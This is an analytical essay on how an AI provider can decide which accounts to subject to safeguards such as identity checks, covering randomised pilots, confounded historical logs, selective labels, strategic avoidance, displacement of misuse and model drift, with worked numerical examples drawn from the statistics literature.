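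Extra reviews could also become less valuable as reviewers tire. If a reviewer catches 90% of abusers when reading 8 accounts a day but only 60% when reading 12, the extra four reviews add nothing, since 8 × 0.9 and 12 × 0.6 both equal 7.2. A provider can check for fatigue by comparing decisions made early and late in a shift, ideally after randomly assigning accounts to time slots.

Some users ignore the demand for a check. If 40% do so and a review costs $20, the average cost per demand is $12, and a provider with money for 2,000 reviews can send about 3,300 demands. If the provider blocks the accounts that don't respond, it prevents their misuse with almost no staff time, but harmless users who missed the message lose access. If it leaves them alone, abusers can avoid the check by doing nothing. The provider should choose between these options before the pilot starts, because the choice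 changes both the effect and the cost that the pilot measures. The provider also needs some spare review capacity, since if 80% of users respond instead of 60%, reviewers will receive a third more accounts than planned.

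## Can a provider's existing records supply the data?

A provider that has spent years checking accounts has a log of whom it checked and what happened afterwards. Learning a rule from that log would be cheaper than running a pilot. But EWM's guarantees rest on assumptions about how the provider chose whom to check, and two of those assumptions are hard to meet together.

If software checks every account above a fixed score, the log contains the full reason for each check. Unconfoundedness then holds, but overlap fails because no account had a chance of being treated differently. If human reviewers use their judgement, similar accounts get different treatment, which provides some overlap. But the reviewers' reasons often go unrecorded, so unconfoundedness may fail. Randomised experiments meet both conditions by design. For other data, Kitagawa and Tetenov call unconfoundedness untestable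 and often controversial, and warn that overlap may fail too.

### Reasons that reviewers don't record

Suppose 1,000 accounts look identical in the log, but reviewers also read the messages and mostly check the accounts whose messages worry them. Suppose also that the check halves misuse, both in those accounts and in the rest.

| | Accounts | Checked | Misuse without a check | Misuse with a check |
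|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying messages | 200 | 160 | 20% | 10% |
| Ordinary messages | 800 | 40 | 2% | 1% |

About 16 of the 200 checked accounts (8.2%) misuse the service, compared with about 23 of the 800 unchecked ones (2.9%). An analyst who has only the log would conclude that the check nearly triples misuse.

Government safety inspections raise the same problem. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that inspections tend to go to workplaces with past accidents or informal complaints. Those accidents and complaints may reflect bad management, which also causes injuries and doesn't appear in the data.

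The bias can also make a harmful treatment look good. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a large American study of hormone replacement therapy. Women who had chosen the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease than women who had not. In a parallel randomised trial, the therapy group had so much more heart disease that the researchers stopped that part of the study early.

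According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), standard methods could correct this kind of bias if the data included everything the decision-makers saw. A provider can bring its data closer to this by requiring reviewers to record their reasons, for example by ticking "threatening language" or "tip from another company". This helps only with future records, and some impressions are hard to record on a form.

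### Thresholds that leave nothing to compare

The regret bound is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the smallest chance that any kind of account had of being checked or of being left unchecked. Under a strict threshold, κ is 0 and the bound is infinite. More data from the same log would not help, because every account above the threshold was checked and none below it was.

A few exceptions to the threshold barely help. If reviewers skip one in 1,000 accounts above it and check one in 1,000 below it, κ is 0.001. The regret bound is then 500 times as large as it would be if reviewers chose accounts by coin flip, and the provider needs 250,000 times as many accounts to reach the same guarantee.

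### Harm that only a check reveals

A human review can prevent misuse, but it also uncovers misuse that the provider would otherwise miss. Suppose reviews cut misuse from 10% to 6%, and reviewers find 90% of the incidents in the accounts they review. In other accounts, the provider learns of only 20% of incidents, mainly through complaints.

| | 1,000 reviewed accounts | 1,000 similar accounts without a review |
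|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 60 | 100 |
| Share the provider finds out about | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 54 | 20 |

Each review prevents 0.04 incidents, but in the records it seems to cause 0.034, so EWM would not select these accounts for review. Choosing which accounts to review at random wouldn't fix this, because the share of misuse detected would still differ between reviewed and unreviewed accounts.

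The provider has to measure outcomes the same way in both groups, for example by having staff review the activity of a random sample from each at the end of the period. If staff found 90% of the incidents in both groups, the provider would estimate rates of 5.4% and 9%, a difference of 3.6 points, which is close to the true four. Even careful examiners miss a lot, though. The IRS, the American tax authority, adjusts the results of its research audits for what its examiners failed to find. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, this adjustment raises the IRS's estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If checked users learn to hide misuse better, the provider will still overestimate the check's benefit.

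Suspensions hide outcomes in a different way, because the provider can't see whether the owner of a suspended account would have done harm. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have committed a crime if released.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while advising a small-loan company. It was easy to test a model that was stricter than the loan officers, because the company knew who had repaid. But it had no repayment data for applicants the officers had refused but the model would have accepted. Similarly, a provider can use its log to see which misusers a stricter suspension rule would have caught, but not what would happen under a more lenient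 one. If the lenient rule spares 1% of all accounts from suspension, the overall incident rate could rise by anywhere from zero to one percentage point. For comparison, the total rate without any checks in the three-group example is only 0.376%.

Analysts can narrow such ranges only by assuming more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers if the recorded characteristics explain who has a known outcome and every kind of case had some chance of having one. It obtains only a range if a judge acted on unrecorded information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree.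 A provider could treat a type of account as harmless if every reviewer clears it, but it would then repeat any mistake that all its reviewers share.

### What the old records can still show

A threshold does allow one fair comparison, between accounts just above it and accounts just below it, as in the study of Facebook's deleted comments. This requires that nothing else changes at the threshold and that users can't deliberately score just below it. A provider can use the result to decide whether to move its threshold slightly, but not to draw conclusions about group B if those accounts score far below it.

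Differences between reviewers can also help. Suppose a rota assigns flagged accounts to reviewers at random, and one reviewer demands verification from 60% of them and another from 40%. If the stricter reviewer would demand it from everyone the other would, comparing outcomes across their caseloads gives the effect of verification on the 20% of accounts whose treatment depended on which reviewer they got. This is hard to use for targeting because nobody can tell in advance which new accounts belong to that 20%, a problem Jin, Xu and colleagues point out about such comparisons in general.

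A more cautious approach is to keep the current rule and change it only where the evidence is strong. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for fixed rules, where there is no overlap. The log records how accounts fare under the current rule. For any change to the rule, the method calculates the worst outcome consistent with the log and with an assumption about how much outcomes can differ between similar kinds of account.

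Suppose a provider checks accounts with a risk score of 70 or more, and 97% of those scoring 70 stay free of misuse. The provider assumes that this share, among checked accounts, changes by at most half a percentage point per point of score. At least 95% of accounts scoring 66 would then stay free of misuse if checked. If only 94% of them do so unchecked, checking them reduces misuse even in the worst case. At a score of 60, the share with checks could be as low as 92%. If 95% of those accounts stay free of misuse without checks, the provider continues to leave them unchecked.

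In a worked example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, everyone benefits from a treatment that the current rule gives only to people above a cut-off. The cautious rule lowers the cut-off part of the way and raises welfare by 2.5%, while treating everyone would raise it by 4.2%. They also applied the method to a scoring system that advises judges on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, using data on 1,891 cases. When they gave new violent crimes little weight, they found a safe way to classify fewer defendants as dangerous. When they gave those crimes a lot of weight, the method kept the existing scoring rule. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

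If the assumption about how quickly outcomes change is right, the cautious rule is no worse than the current one, apart from sampling error. The provider can't fully test that assumption with the log, because the log has no outcomes for checks below the threshold.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) relax the overlap condition in another way in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. They choose the rule with the highest lower confidence limit, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do. This penalises rules that differ greatly from past practice, because their estimates are the least certain. To find a good rule, the method needs data only on the decisions that the best rule would make. In the three-group example, the best rule checks B and leaves A and C alone, so the provider needs some checked accounts from B and some unchecked ones from A and C, but it need not have checked anyone in C.

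This is much less demanding than ordinary overlap, but a provider that has always checked A and never B still has no relevant data. The method also requires the exact probability of each past check. A provider knows these probabilities if its software selected the checks at random, but not if reviewers used their judgement.

### How much hidden bias would change the answer?

Kallus and Zhou deal with unrecorded reasons by limiting how much they could have mattered. Let e(x) be the share of accounts of type x that the provider checked, and e(x, u) an account's true chance of a check given the unrecorded facts u. The limit, Γ, applies to the ratio of the odds:

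1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means that unrecorded reasons did not affect which accounts were checked. Suppose reviewers checked 4,000 of the 20,000 accounts in group B, so e(x) is 0.2. With Γ = 2, an account's true chance of being checked was between 11% and 33%.

In the log, 1% of the checked accounts and 4% of the unchecked ones had incidents. Under unconfoundedness, each checked account represents 5 accounts. With Γ = 2, it could represent between 3 and 9. In the worst case for the check, the 40 checked accounts with incidents represent 9 accounts each and the others represent 3 each, which raises the incident rate with a check to 2.9%. The same reasoning for unchecked accounts lowers the rate without a check to 3.0%, so the check still prevents a little misuse in the worst case.

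Jin, Xu and colleagues call this bound loose and derive an exact one. In the worst case above, the 4,000 checked accounts represent only 12,240 of the group's 20,000 accounts. If the total must equal 20,000, the worst-case rates are 1.8% with a check and 3.6% without one. The check then looks useful for any Γ below 4.

To choose Γ, an analyst can leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and see how much the estimated odds of a check change. If the largest change is a factor of two, an analyst who sets Γ = 2 assumes that no unrecorded reason mattered more than that characteristic. This may be too optimistic when human reviewers decide on the checks. In the example of the worrying messages, the unrecorded facts multiplied the odds of a check by 16.

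Kallus and Zhou then choose the rule with the best worst-case improvement over current practice. If Γ is large enough, the chosen rule does no worse than current practice, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. Their method still needs overlap, so it is useful for logs of human decisions but not for logs of decisions made by strict thresholds. The choice of method can also change the conclusions a great deal. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, Jin, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary EWM would enrol no children, while their own method gave priority to children with poorer families and less educated mothers.

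### Adding chance to future checks

All these methods replace missing data with assumptions. A provider can instead collect better data by making a small share of its decisions at random.

The IRS already selects about 15,000 returns a year for research audits, at random within groups based on income and tax credits. It chooses its other audits partly with a risk score trained only on the random audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with the IRS and used past audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method in which a return's chance of an audit rises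 with its predicted risk. It gave unbiased but less precise estimates and brought in about as much money as the other methods.

An IMF technical note also favours random audits over risk-based ones for estimating how much tax goes unpaid. Ireland audits about 400 randomly chosen taxpayers a year. In a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the tax authority says these audits test its risk criteria and ensure that nobody is exempt from audit.

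An AI provider could review a random sample of accounts that its classifiers did not flag. It should sample more heavily from the riskier groups, because 960 of every 1,000 accounts drawn from the whole user base would come from group C, and those 960 would contain about one incident in total. *Sample size determination for risk‐based tax auditing* (Dellaportas, Ioannidis and Kotsogiannis, 2021) studies how large a tax authority's first random sample should be before it starts auditing by risk.

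A random audit mainly shows what people did before they were checked, so it measures risk, not the effect of a check. To estimate the effect, the provider must compare the later behaviour of audited and unaudited users. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* made this kind of comparison and found that British taxpayers became less compliant after a random audit found nothing wrong, while those caught underpaying became more compliant. Random audits also burden honest people, as critics of the American programme have complained.

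A shortage of reviewers makes it easier to experiment. When a rule selects more accounts than reviewers can check, the provider can choose among them by lottery. The checked and unchecked accounts in the lottery are then comparable, and every check still goes to an account that the rule selected. The lottery provides no evidence about accounts that the rule did not select.

The lottery doesn't have to be even. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, give people at higher risk a better chance of treatment without making it certain. If outcomes vary equally with and without treatment, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

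1/p + 1/(1 − p)

where p is the chance of treatment. This equals 4 when p is 0.5 and 6.25 when p is 0.8. Checking 80% of a group instead of half therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many accounts for the same precision, but checking 95% takes more than five times as many. Using data from social services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Wilder and Welle found that a programme could often achieve 90% of the possible benefit of targeting by need while needing less than twice the sample of an ordinary trial. Their designs aim to estimate the average effect, so finding out which users respond best would take more data.

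If accounts wait in a queue for review, the provider can randomise their priority. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which riskier people have a better chance of joining the fast queue, and staff then work through the queues as usual. If when people arrive is unrelated to how they would fare, an analyst can compare similar people who did and didn't get treatment. This assumption might fail if, for example, attackers arrive in waves when reviewers are busiest. The analyst can then compare people by the queue they were randomly assigned, which gives the effect only on those who would get treatment in the faster queue but not in a slower one.

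The design assumes that it matters only whether someone is eventually treated, not when. This assumption suits human review poorly, because a late review prevents less misuse than a prompt one. A provider could instead compare a fast queue with a slow queue to measure the benefit of priority.

Adaptive experiments start by giving each option an equal chance, then shift towards whatever seems to work. Fewer people get the worse option, but the experiment collects little data on options that look bad early on. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies cases in which the chance of the less favoured option may fall as low as t^(−α) by round t. Worst-case regret then shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−α)/2). With α = 1/2, halving the regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary trial.

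Whitehouse and colleagues also estimate how much the best rule in a class would gain over a simple baseline, such as checking nobody. If the upper confidence limit on that gain is less than the cost of building a targeted rule, the rule isn't worth building. For AI safeguards, the main practical problem with adapting the chances is delay. If each outcome takes 90 days to observe, the provider can adjust them only about four times a year.

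Large platforms already run randomised experiments for commercial purposes. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snap estimates which users respond to advertising, using experiments that cover hundreds of millions of people. The researchers left out experiments with fewer than 10,000 users in the control group, and their models worked better with experiments from the past 90 days than with ones up to 180 days old. Records of AI misuse may go out of date even faster, since both the models and the attackers change.

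### How large should a pilot be?

A common rule of thumb for the number of accounts in each arm of a trial is

n = 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the average incident rate across the two arms and δ is the difference the provider wants to detect. With this many accounts, it has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Group | Average incident rate, p | Effect of the check, δ | Accounts per arm |
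|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 1 point | 13,800 |
| B | 2.5% | 3 points | 430 |
| C | 0.075% | 0.05 points | 48,000 |

Group B needs only a tiny pilot. Group A needs about 27,500 accounts across the two arms but has only 20,000. If the provider used them all, it would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect in one month. The provider could also run the pilot for longer.

A pilot in group C would use more than two months of the provider's entire capacity. The provider could use fewer checks by comparing about 24,000 checked accounts with a very large number of unchecked ones, which add almost no work. But it doesn't need this experiment, because C's low risk already rules the group out for extra safeguards.

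These numbers hold only if the provider records every incident. If it records only one in five in each arm, the pilot for B needs about 2,200 accounts per arm instead of 430. The provider also has to guess the size of the effect beforehand, and if the true effect is half as large as the guess, it needs roughly four times as many accounts.

### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard at random?

Wilder and Welle think officials are justified in hesitating to deny help to high-risk people for the sake of evidence. Lee and colleagues add that passing over urgent cases for less urgent ones would violate the purpose of many programmes. The objection is stronger in one respect for AI misuse, because patients in a medical trial usually agree to take part, while the future victims of a scam can't agree to let a provider leave the scammer unchecked.

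The usual defence of running a trial is that nobody knows whether the safeguard works. Doctors who prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease thought they were protecting their patients, but a trial showed otherwise. A provider that refuses to test its safeguards may be burdening thousands of harmless users for no benefit and failing to protect people it could have helped. The defence is weaker when there is already good evidence that a safeguard works, and it fails if the provider does not intend to act on the results.

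Whether the pilot causes or prevents incidents depends on what the provider does now. If it currently checks everyone in group B and stops checking 430 randomly chosen users, about 13 more incidents will occur that month. If it currently checks nobody in B and starts checking 430 randomly chosen users, about 13 fewer will occur. Both pilots give the same information about the effect of the check.

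At $6 each, the 430 added checks impose a burden of about $2,600, mostly on harmless users. A provider with no spare capacity must also take the checks from elsewhere. Taking them from group A would allow about four more incidents there, still fewer than the 13 prevented in group B. A provider should therefore usually begin with users who would otherwise get no check.

That won't show whether long-standing checks on high-risk users do any good. To find out, the provider has to withhold some of them. A pilot of the recommended size causes about n·δ = 16·p(1 − p)/δ extra incidents, so the harm is smaller when the check is more effective. If the check in group A lowers the rate only from 10% to 9%, the pilot causes about 138 extra incidents. If it lowers the rate to 3%, the provider needs only about 200 accounts per arm, and the pilot causes about 14. The provider should therefore start small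 and stop as soon as a large effect is clear.

This calculation treats all incidents alike. Fourteen more spam campaigns may be acceptable in order to learn whether a check works, but one more credible attempt to build a weapon is not. The provider should exclude accounts that show signs of such danger before it draws lots, even though it then won't learn from the pilot how well checks work on them.

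## What happens when users respond to the rule?

A randomised pilot measures the effect of checks only while it runs. Once a rule is in force, users may adjust to it, take their misuse elsewhere or gain access to a more capable model. The regret bound does not account for these changes, because it assumes that future users resemble those in the data and that a check affects only the user who faces it.

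A short calculation shows how much of the guarantee survives. Let W(G) be the welfare of rule G if everyone behaves as in the pilot, and W′(G) its welfare once it is in force. If the two differ by at most Δ for every rule in the class, then

regret in force ≤ regret in the pilot population + 2Δ

The best rule may do up to Δ better than the pilot suggested, and the learned rule up to Δ worse, so the regret can grow by up to 2Δ. More pilot data reduces the sampling error in the bound but not this 2Δ term. In the three-group example, the best rule averts 0.0006 incidents per account, so with a Δ of 0.0003 the bound no longer guarantees that the learned rule averts any.

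### Users who want to avoid the check

A pilot assigns checks at random, so users gain nothing by appearing different. Once users know the rule for assigning checks, they can benefit from changing how they appear. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) models this as a game in which a planner announces the chance of treatment for each set of characteristics, people choose which characteristics to show, and the planner then treats them as announced. People may want the treatment or want to avoid it, and changing their characteristics may have drawbacks for them.

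The average effect among users who show characteristics x now depends on the rule, because the rule influences who shows them. Munro therefore writes it as τ(π, x). Slightly raising the chance of a check for these users changes welfare in proportion to

f(π, x)·τ(π, x) + s(π, x)

where f(π, x) is the share of users who show x, and s(π, x) is the effect of people changing their characteristics in response. If nobody responds, s is zero, and a provider with enough checks should check everyone whose effect is positive. If s is negative and large enough, the provider should check some of those users only with a certain probability.

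Suppose, in the three-group example, that owners of group B accounts can make them look like group C accounts, which the provider doesn't check. If the provider checks a share p of the accounts that still look like B, a share 0.8p of the owners respond by disguising their accounts. Each check still averts 0.03 incidents.

| Chance of a check | Accounts that still look like B | Accounts checked | Incidents averted |
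|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 120 |
| 62.5% | 10,000 | 6,250 | 188 |
| 25% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 120 |

Based on the pilot, we would have expected checking all of B to avert 600 incidents. Lowering the chance of a check from 100% to 99% averts about 1.2 fewer incidents among the 4,000 accounts that still look like B. But about 160 more accounts then continue to look like B, and checking those averts about 4.8 incidents.

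If the owners in group A don't respond to the rule, checking all of A averts 200 incidents. In that case A is a better target than B, even though the pilot found an effect three times as large in B. The best plan for 20,000 checks uses 6,250 on B and 13,750 on A, and averts about 325 incidents.

This pattern is plausible because an identity check deters opportunists who want to avoid it, while professional criminals who pass it easily have less reason to hide from it. Targeting the users on whom the check has the largest effect may therefore provoke the most avoidance.

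Randomisation doesn't always help. If only a share 0.4p of the owners responded, the provider should check every account that looks like B, which would avert 360 incidents. When the response is proportional to p, as it is here, randomising helps only if checking every such account would make more than half of them stop looking like B. Randomising is also a poor idea if users can lose the suspicious characteristic only by giving up the misuse, because a guaranteed check then deters the most misuse.

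Even where randomising helps, the gain may be small. Munro's *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, an earlier version of the same paper, describes a hypothetical shop that wants to send coupons only to customers who wouldn't otherwise buy. It targets people who leave goods in their online basket, and some customers who would have paid full price start doing the same. Average profit is $5.63 per customer if everyone who leaves goods in the basket gets a coupon, and $5.70 if a random 75% of them do. Without imitation it would be $6.88, so randomising recovers about 6% of the loss.

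Munro also tested whether people respond to such incentives, using two waves of an online survey with 316 people in each. In the second wave, anyone who solved an optional maths problem received a $1 bonus. Among people who said they didn't like maths, the share with the right answer rose from 29% to 48%. The experiment shows that a small incentive can change what a characteristic indicates about a person, although abusers avoiding a check may behave differently from people seeking a dollar.

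### When the number of checks is fixed

*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) adds a capacity limit, so each person's treatment also depends on how everyone else responds. Its main example is a college that admits the applicants with the highest scores. When many applicants raise their scores, the cut-off rises, which changes what the next year's applicants do. Under certain conditions, including enough randomness in people's scores, the cut-off eventually settles.

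When selection brings checks, people try to lower their scores instead. If some succeed and the provider still uses all its places, the cut-off falls and other people face checks. Suppose 8,000 owners in B avoid selection and the next accounts on the list come from C. The 8,000 checks moved to C avert 4 incidents instead of 240, and nearly all of them burden harmless users, so the provider would do better to leave those places empty.

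Sahoo and Wager simulated admissions using data on 14,915 American students, with assumed costs of raising grades and test scores. The college could admit 30% of applicants and wanted to maximise the months applicants spent in further study. A rule that was learned from a randomised trial and ignored strategic behaviour achieved 4.02 months per applicant. A rule that allowed for applicants' responses achieved 5.10, and one that also allowed for the moving cut-off achieved 5.95. When the aim was academic performance, the three rules differed by less than 5%, so the loss from ignoring strategic behaviour depends heavily on the aim.

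A provider can relearn its rule from new randomised data. It should keep the main rule in force and randomise checks for only a small share of users, since a fully randomised pilot would remove users' incentive to respond to the rule. The regret bound then applies to users as they behave under the current rule, but they may change their behaviour again under a new one.

Munro instead proposes trying a series of rules, measuring total welfare under each and using the results to choose the next. These measurements also reflect any misuse that the rule deters, but the method is difficult to use when harm is rare. Without checks, the three groups cause 3,760 incidents a month, and that number would vary by about 60 by chance. If one rule averted 188 incidents a month and another averted 120, trying each for a month would not reliably show which was better.

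A simpler defence is to use characteristics that are hard to change. Earlier research by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, which Sahoo and Wager cite, found that the best predictions give less weight to data that people can manipulate. But in the admissions simulation, richer students could raise their grades more easily and also tended to study for longer, so the best rule for maximising months of study gave grades a high weight. A provider should therefore consider which users can easily change a characteristic. If harmless users can and abusers can't, their response helps to separate the two groups. A provider may have other reasons not to use some characteristics that are very hard to change, such as nationality.

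### How much should users know about the rule?

Sahoo and Wager note that people's characteristics are plausibly unaffected by a rule they don't know. This is the statistical argument for secrecy, and a reasonable one for keeping exact weights and cut-offs private. But secrecy probably works worst against persistent abusers, who can learn what triggers the checks by meeting them repeatedly, while a harmless user who faces one demand learns almost nothing.

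Users also have a claim to know why a provider has singled them out. A security researcher who isn't told the reason can't explain that the suspicious activity was part of their job, and the provider may never discover that its rule makes this mistake. The EU's right to contest certain automated decisions is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision.

Users have a stronger claim to an explanation and an appeal when they stand to lose more. A general explanation may be enough for a five-minute selfie check. Someone who loses an account they need for work should be told what activity led to the decision and be able to appeal to a person who can reverse it.

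A provider can satisfy most of this claim without publishing a formula. It can list the kinds of information it uses, as OpenAI does for age prediction, give each affected user the main reason, and let outside auditors examine the weights and cut-offs. It should also design the rule expecting its details to leak. In Munro's model, people know the rule, so a rule that performs well there doesn't need to be secret. If publication would ruin a rule, the rule probably depends too much on things that abusers can easily change.

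Randomisation makes it less risky to be open about the rule, because a user who knows the odds still can't predict whether they will be checked. However, a user can't contest the result of a lottery the way they can contest a factual mistake. I therefore think the provider should base suspensions on evidence about the individual, and accept that abusers will learn something from its explanations.

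### Misuse that moves elsewhere

A provider that looks only at its own platform can't tell whether misuse has stopped or moved elsewhere. Users may switch to another company's service or to a downloadable model, which runs on their own computer, where the provider's checks don't apply.

Age-verification laws show how large this difference can be. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of those states, while its two biggest competitors ignored the laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 American users as the restrictions spread from state to state. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites:

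- 50 were on sites that never restricted access.
- 30 continued on restricted sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which mask a user's location.
- 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 ended.

Only 10 of the 50 affected hours ended, even though a site that counted visitors by their apparent location would seem to have lost everyone in a blocked state. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to smaller sites outside the top 25, and the pattern remained stable for several weeks.

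*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, while searches for a large noncompliant site were up 48.1% and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that nearly all the visitors lost by the compliant site went to the noncompliant one.

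The exact shares probably won't apply to AI. Brown and colleagues observed only adults and could not see private browsing, and they studied a statewide block, which differs from a check on selected users. Adult sites are also close substitutes for each other, whereas a weaker AI model may be of little use to someone planning a complicated fraud.

To allow for displacement, a provider can replace a(x), the number of incidents that a check averts on its platform, with

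a(x)·[1 − d(x)·h(x)]

where d(x) is the share of that misuse that moves elsewhere, and h(x) is the harm it does there relative to the harm it would have done on the platform. If half of group B's misuse moves and is equally harmful, 20,000 checks avert 300 incidents instead of 600. At a burden of $6 per check, averting an incident must now be worth at least $400, up from $200, to justify the checks.

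If the same share of misuse moves to other services in every group, the provider's priorities don't change. But if 80% of B's misuse moves and none of A's does, checking B averts 120 incidents, compared with 200 for A. If the misuse that moves also becomes 1.5 times as harmful because the other service has weaker safeguards, checking B increases total harm by the equivalent of 120 incidents, while the provider still records 600 averted.

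Displacement within a platform can distort the pilot even more. Suppose that 10,000 accounts in B face checks and another 10,000 don't. The checks stop 300 incidents in the checked accounts, but half of those move to the unchecked accounts. The incident rate is then 1% with a check and 5.5% without, so the checks appear to reduce it by 4.5 percentage points. Overall, they prevented only 150 incidents, or 1.5 per hundred checks.

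In these cases, EWM at best finds a good rule for reducing recorded misuse on the platform. To measure total harm, providers could pool incident reports, or randomise the checks by region and compare fraud complaints. The regional comparison would capture misuse that moves between services within a region, but it would be imprecise with few regions. A provider that can't measure displacement can still calculate how much would change its decision. If none of A's misuse moves and displaced misuse is equally harmful, B remains the better target unless more than two-thirds of its misuse moves.

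### Users who affect each other

When the people affected are on the same platform, the provider can include them in its estimate of welfare. Suppose that a user's outcome depends on their own check and on how many of their contacts face one. Let m(d, k, x) be the average outcome of users with characteristics x, where d shows whether they face a check and k is the number of their contacts who do. The welfare of a rule is the average, over all users, of

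m(π(Xᵢ), Kᵢ(π), Xᵢ)

where Kᵢ(π) is the number of user i's contacts whom the rule would check.

Viviano's extension of EWM to networks uses this kind of welfare to decide who gets treated. This is difficult because each combination of checks may be rare. In a pilot that assigns checks by coin flip, a user with two contacts has a one-in-eight chance of having no check while both contacts face one, so the estimate must count each such user eight times. With ten contacts, the chance that all ten face a check and the user doesn't is 1 in 2,048.

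*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (Chen and You, 2026) covers decisions that change the network itself. For example, a teacher's seating plan affects which pupils become friends, and those friendships affect their results. Chen and You model which relationships form under each plan and how those relationships affect outcomes, then average over the possible networks. A check might similarly break up a group of abusers or lead them to form a new one.

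The regret bounds depend on the number of independent clusters, such as classrooms, not just the number of people. A provider with 100,000 users in 1,000 equally large organisations may have only 1,000 independent observations. In the worst case, its standard errors would be ten times as large as if all users were independent.

Spillovers may also depend on how strongly each person responds. If the organiser of a scam gives up when asked for identification, the helpers may stop too, but an organiser who passes the check may carry on with the same helpers. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, simulated this kind of problem in networks of 100 people, with a budget to treat 10% of them. They compared several ways of ranking people for treatment with a ranking that used everyone's true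 response.

When responses varied most, ranking people by their number of contacts fell 47% short, and using responses predicted from recorded characteristics did no better. Using responses measured in a pilot reduced the shortfall to 33%. All the outcomes were simulated, but the result is a reason for providers to record how individual accounts respond during a pilot. None of these methods accounts for misuse that moves off the platform unless the provider can also measure outcomes elsewhere.

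### New models and changing effects

The effects of the safeguards can change even if nobody reacts to the rule. A new model may help with a kind of misuse that the old one couldn't help with, or make an existing kind more profitable. The mix of users may also change, which is easier to handle.

If only the mix of users changes, the provider can reweight its pilot, as described earlier. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that worst-case regret in the new population still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the weights have an upper limit and τ(x) is the same in both populations. If there is no limit on checks and the class contains the ideal rule, the provider doesn't need to reweight, because the effect is still positive for the same users.

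Large weights make the estimates noisier. If a type of user grows from 1% of the pilot to 10% of the user base, each of its pilot accounts gets a weight of 10. If scores vary equally across types, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 55% as many accounts. Weighting can't correct for a type that was absent from the pilot, because there are no accounts of that type to weight.

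Reweighting fails when the effects themselves change. It estimates

Σ p_new(x)·τ_old(x)

over the types that the rule checks, but the provider needs

Σ p_new(x)·τ_new(x)

Suppose the three groups stay the same size, so every weight is 1. A new model makes scams so profitable that most opportunists in B are willing to show identification, and the effect of a check there falls from 3 points to 0.5. The estimate from the reweighted pilot is still that 20,000 checks on B will prevent 600 incidents, but the checks prevent only 100. Checking A instead would prevent 200, yet more data from the old pilot would only make the provider more confident in choosing B.

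Some changes, such as a new model that doubles every effect, don't alter which users are best to check when the number of places is fixed. Doubled effects may still give the provider reason to pay for more places.

The provider can detect harmful changes by continuing to withhold checks from a small random group. Withholding them from 500 of B's 20,000 accounts would allow about 15 extra incidents a month if the checks kept their original effect. The monthly estimate of that effect would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the provider would probably notice a fall from 3 points to 0.5 within a month or two.

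The provider must also decide how much old data to keep. Suppose the effect drifts by 0.2 points a month. Averaging m months of estimates reduces the standard error to 0.9/√m points but makes the average lag the current effect by about 0.1·m points. The sum of these two errors is smallest at about three months. After a major release, the provider should discard old data sooner for the kinds of misuse that the new model affects.

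To learn sooner, the provider can stage the release by giving the new model to a random tenth of users, randomising checks among them, and estimating the new effects before everyone else gets access. This works only for misuse that appears quickly. For misuse that takes longer to appear, risk-based targeting may be safer at first, because the provider can often learn who misuses a new capability before it learns whom a check would stop.
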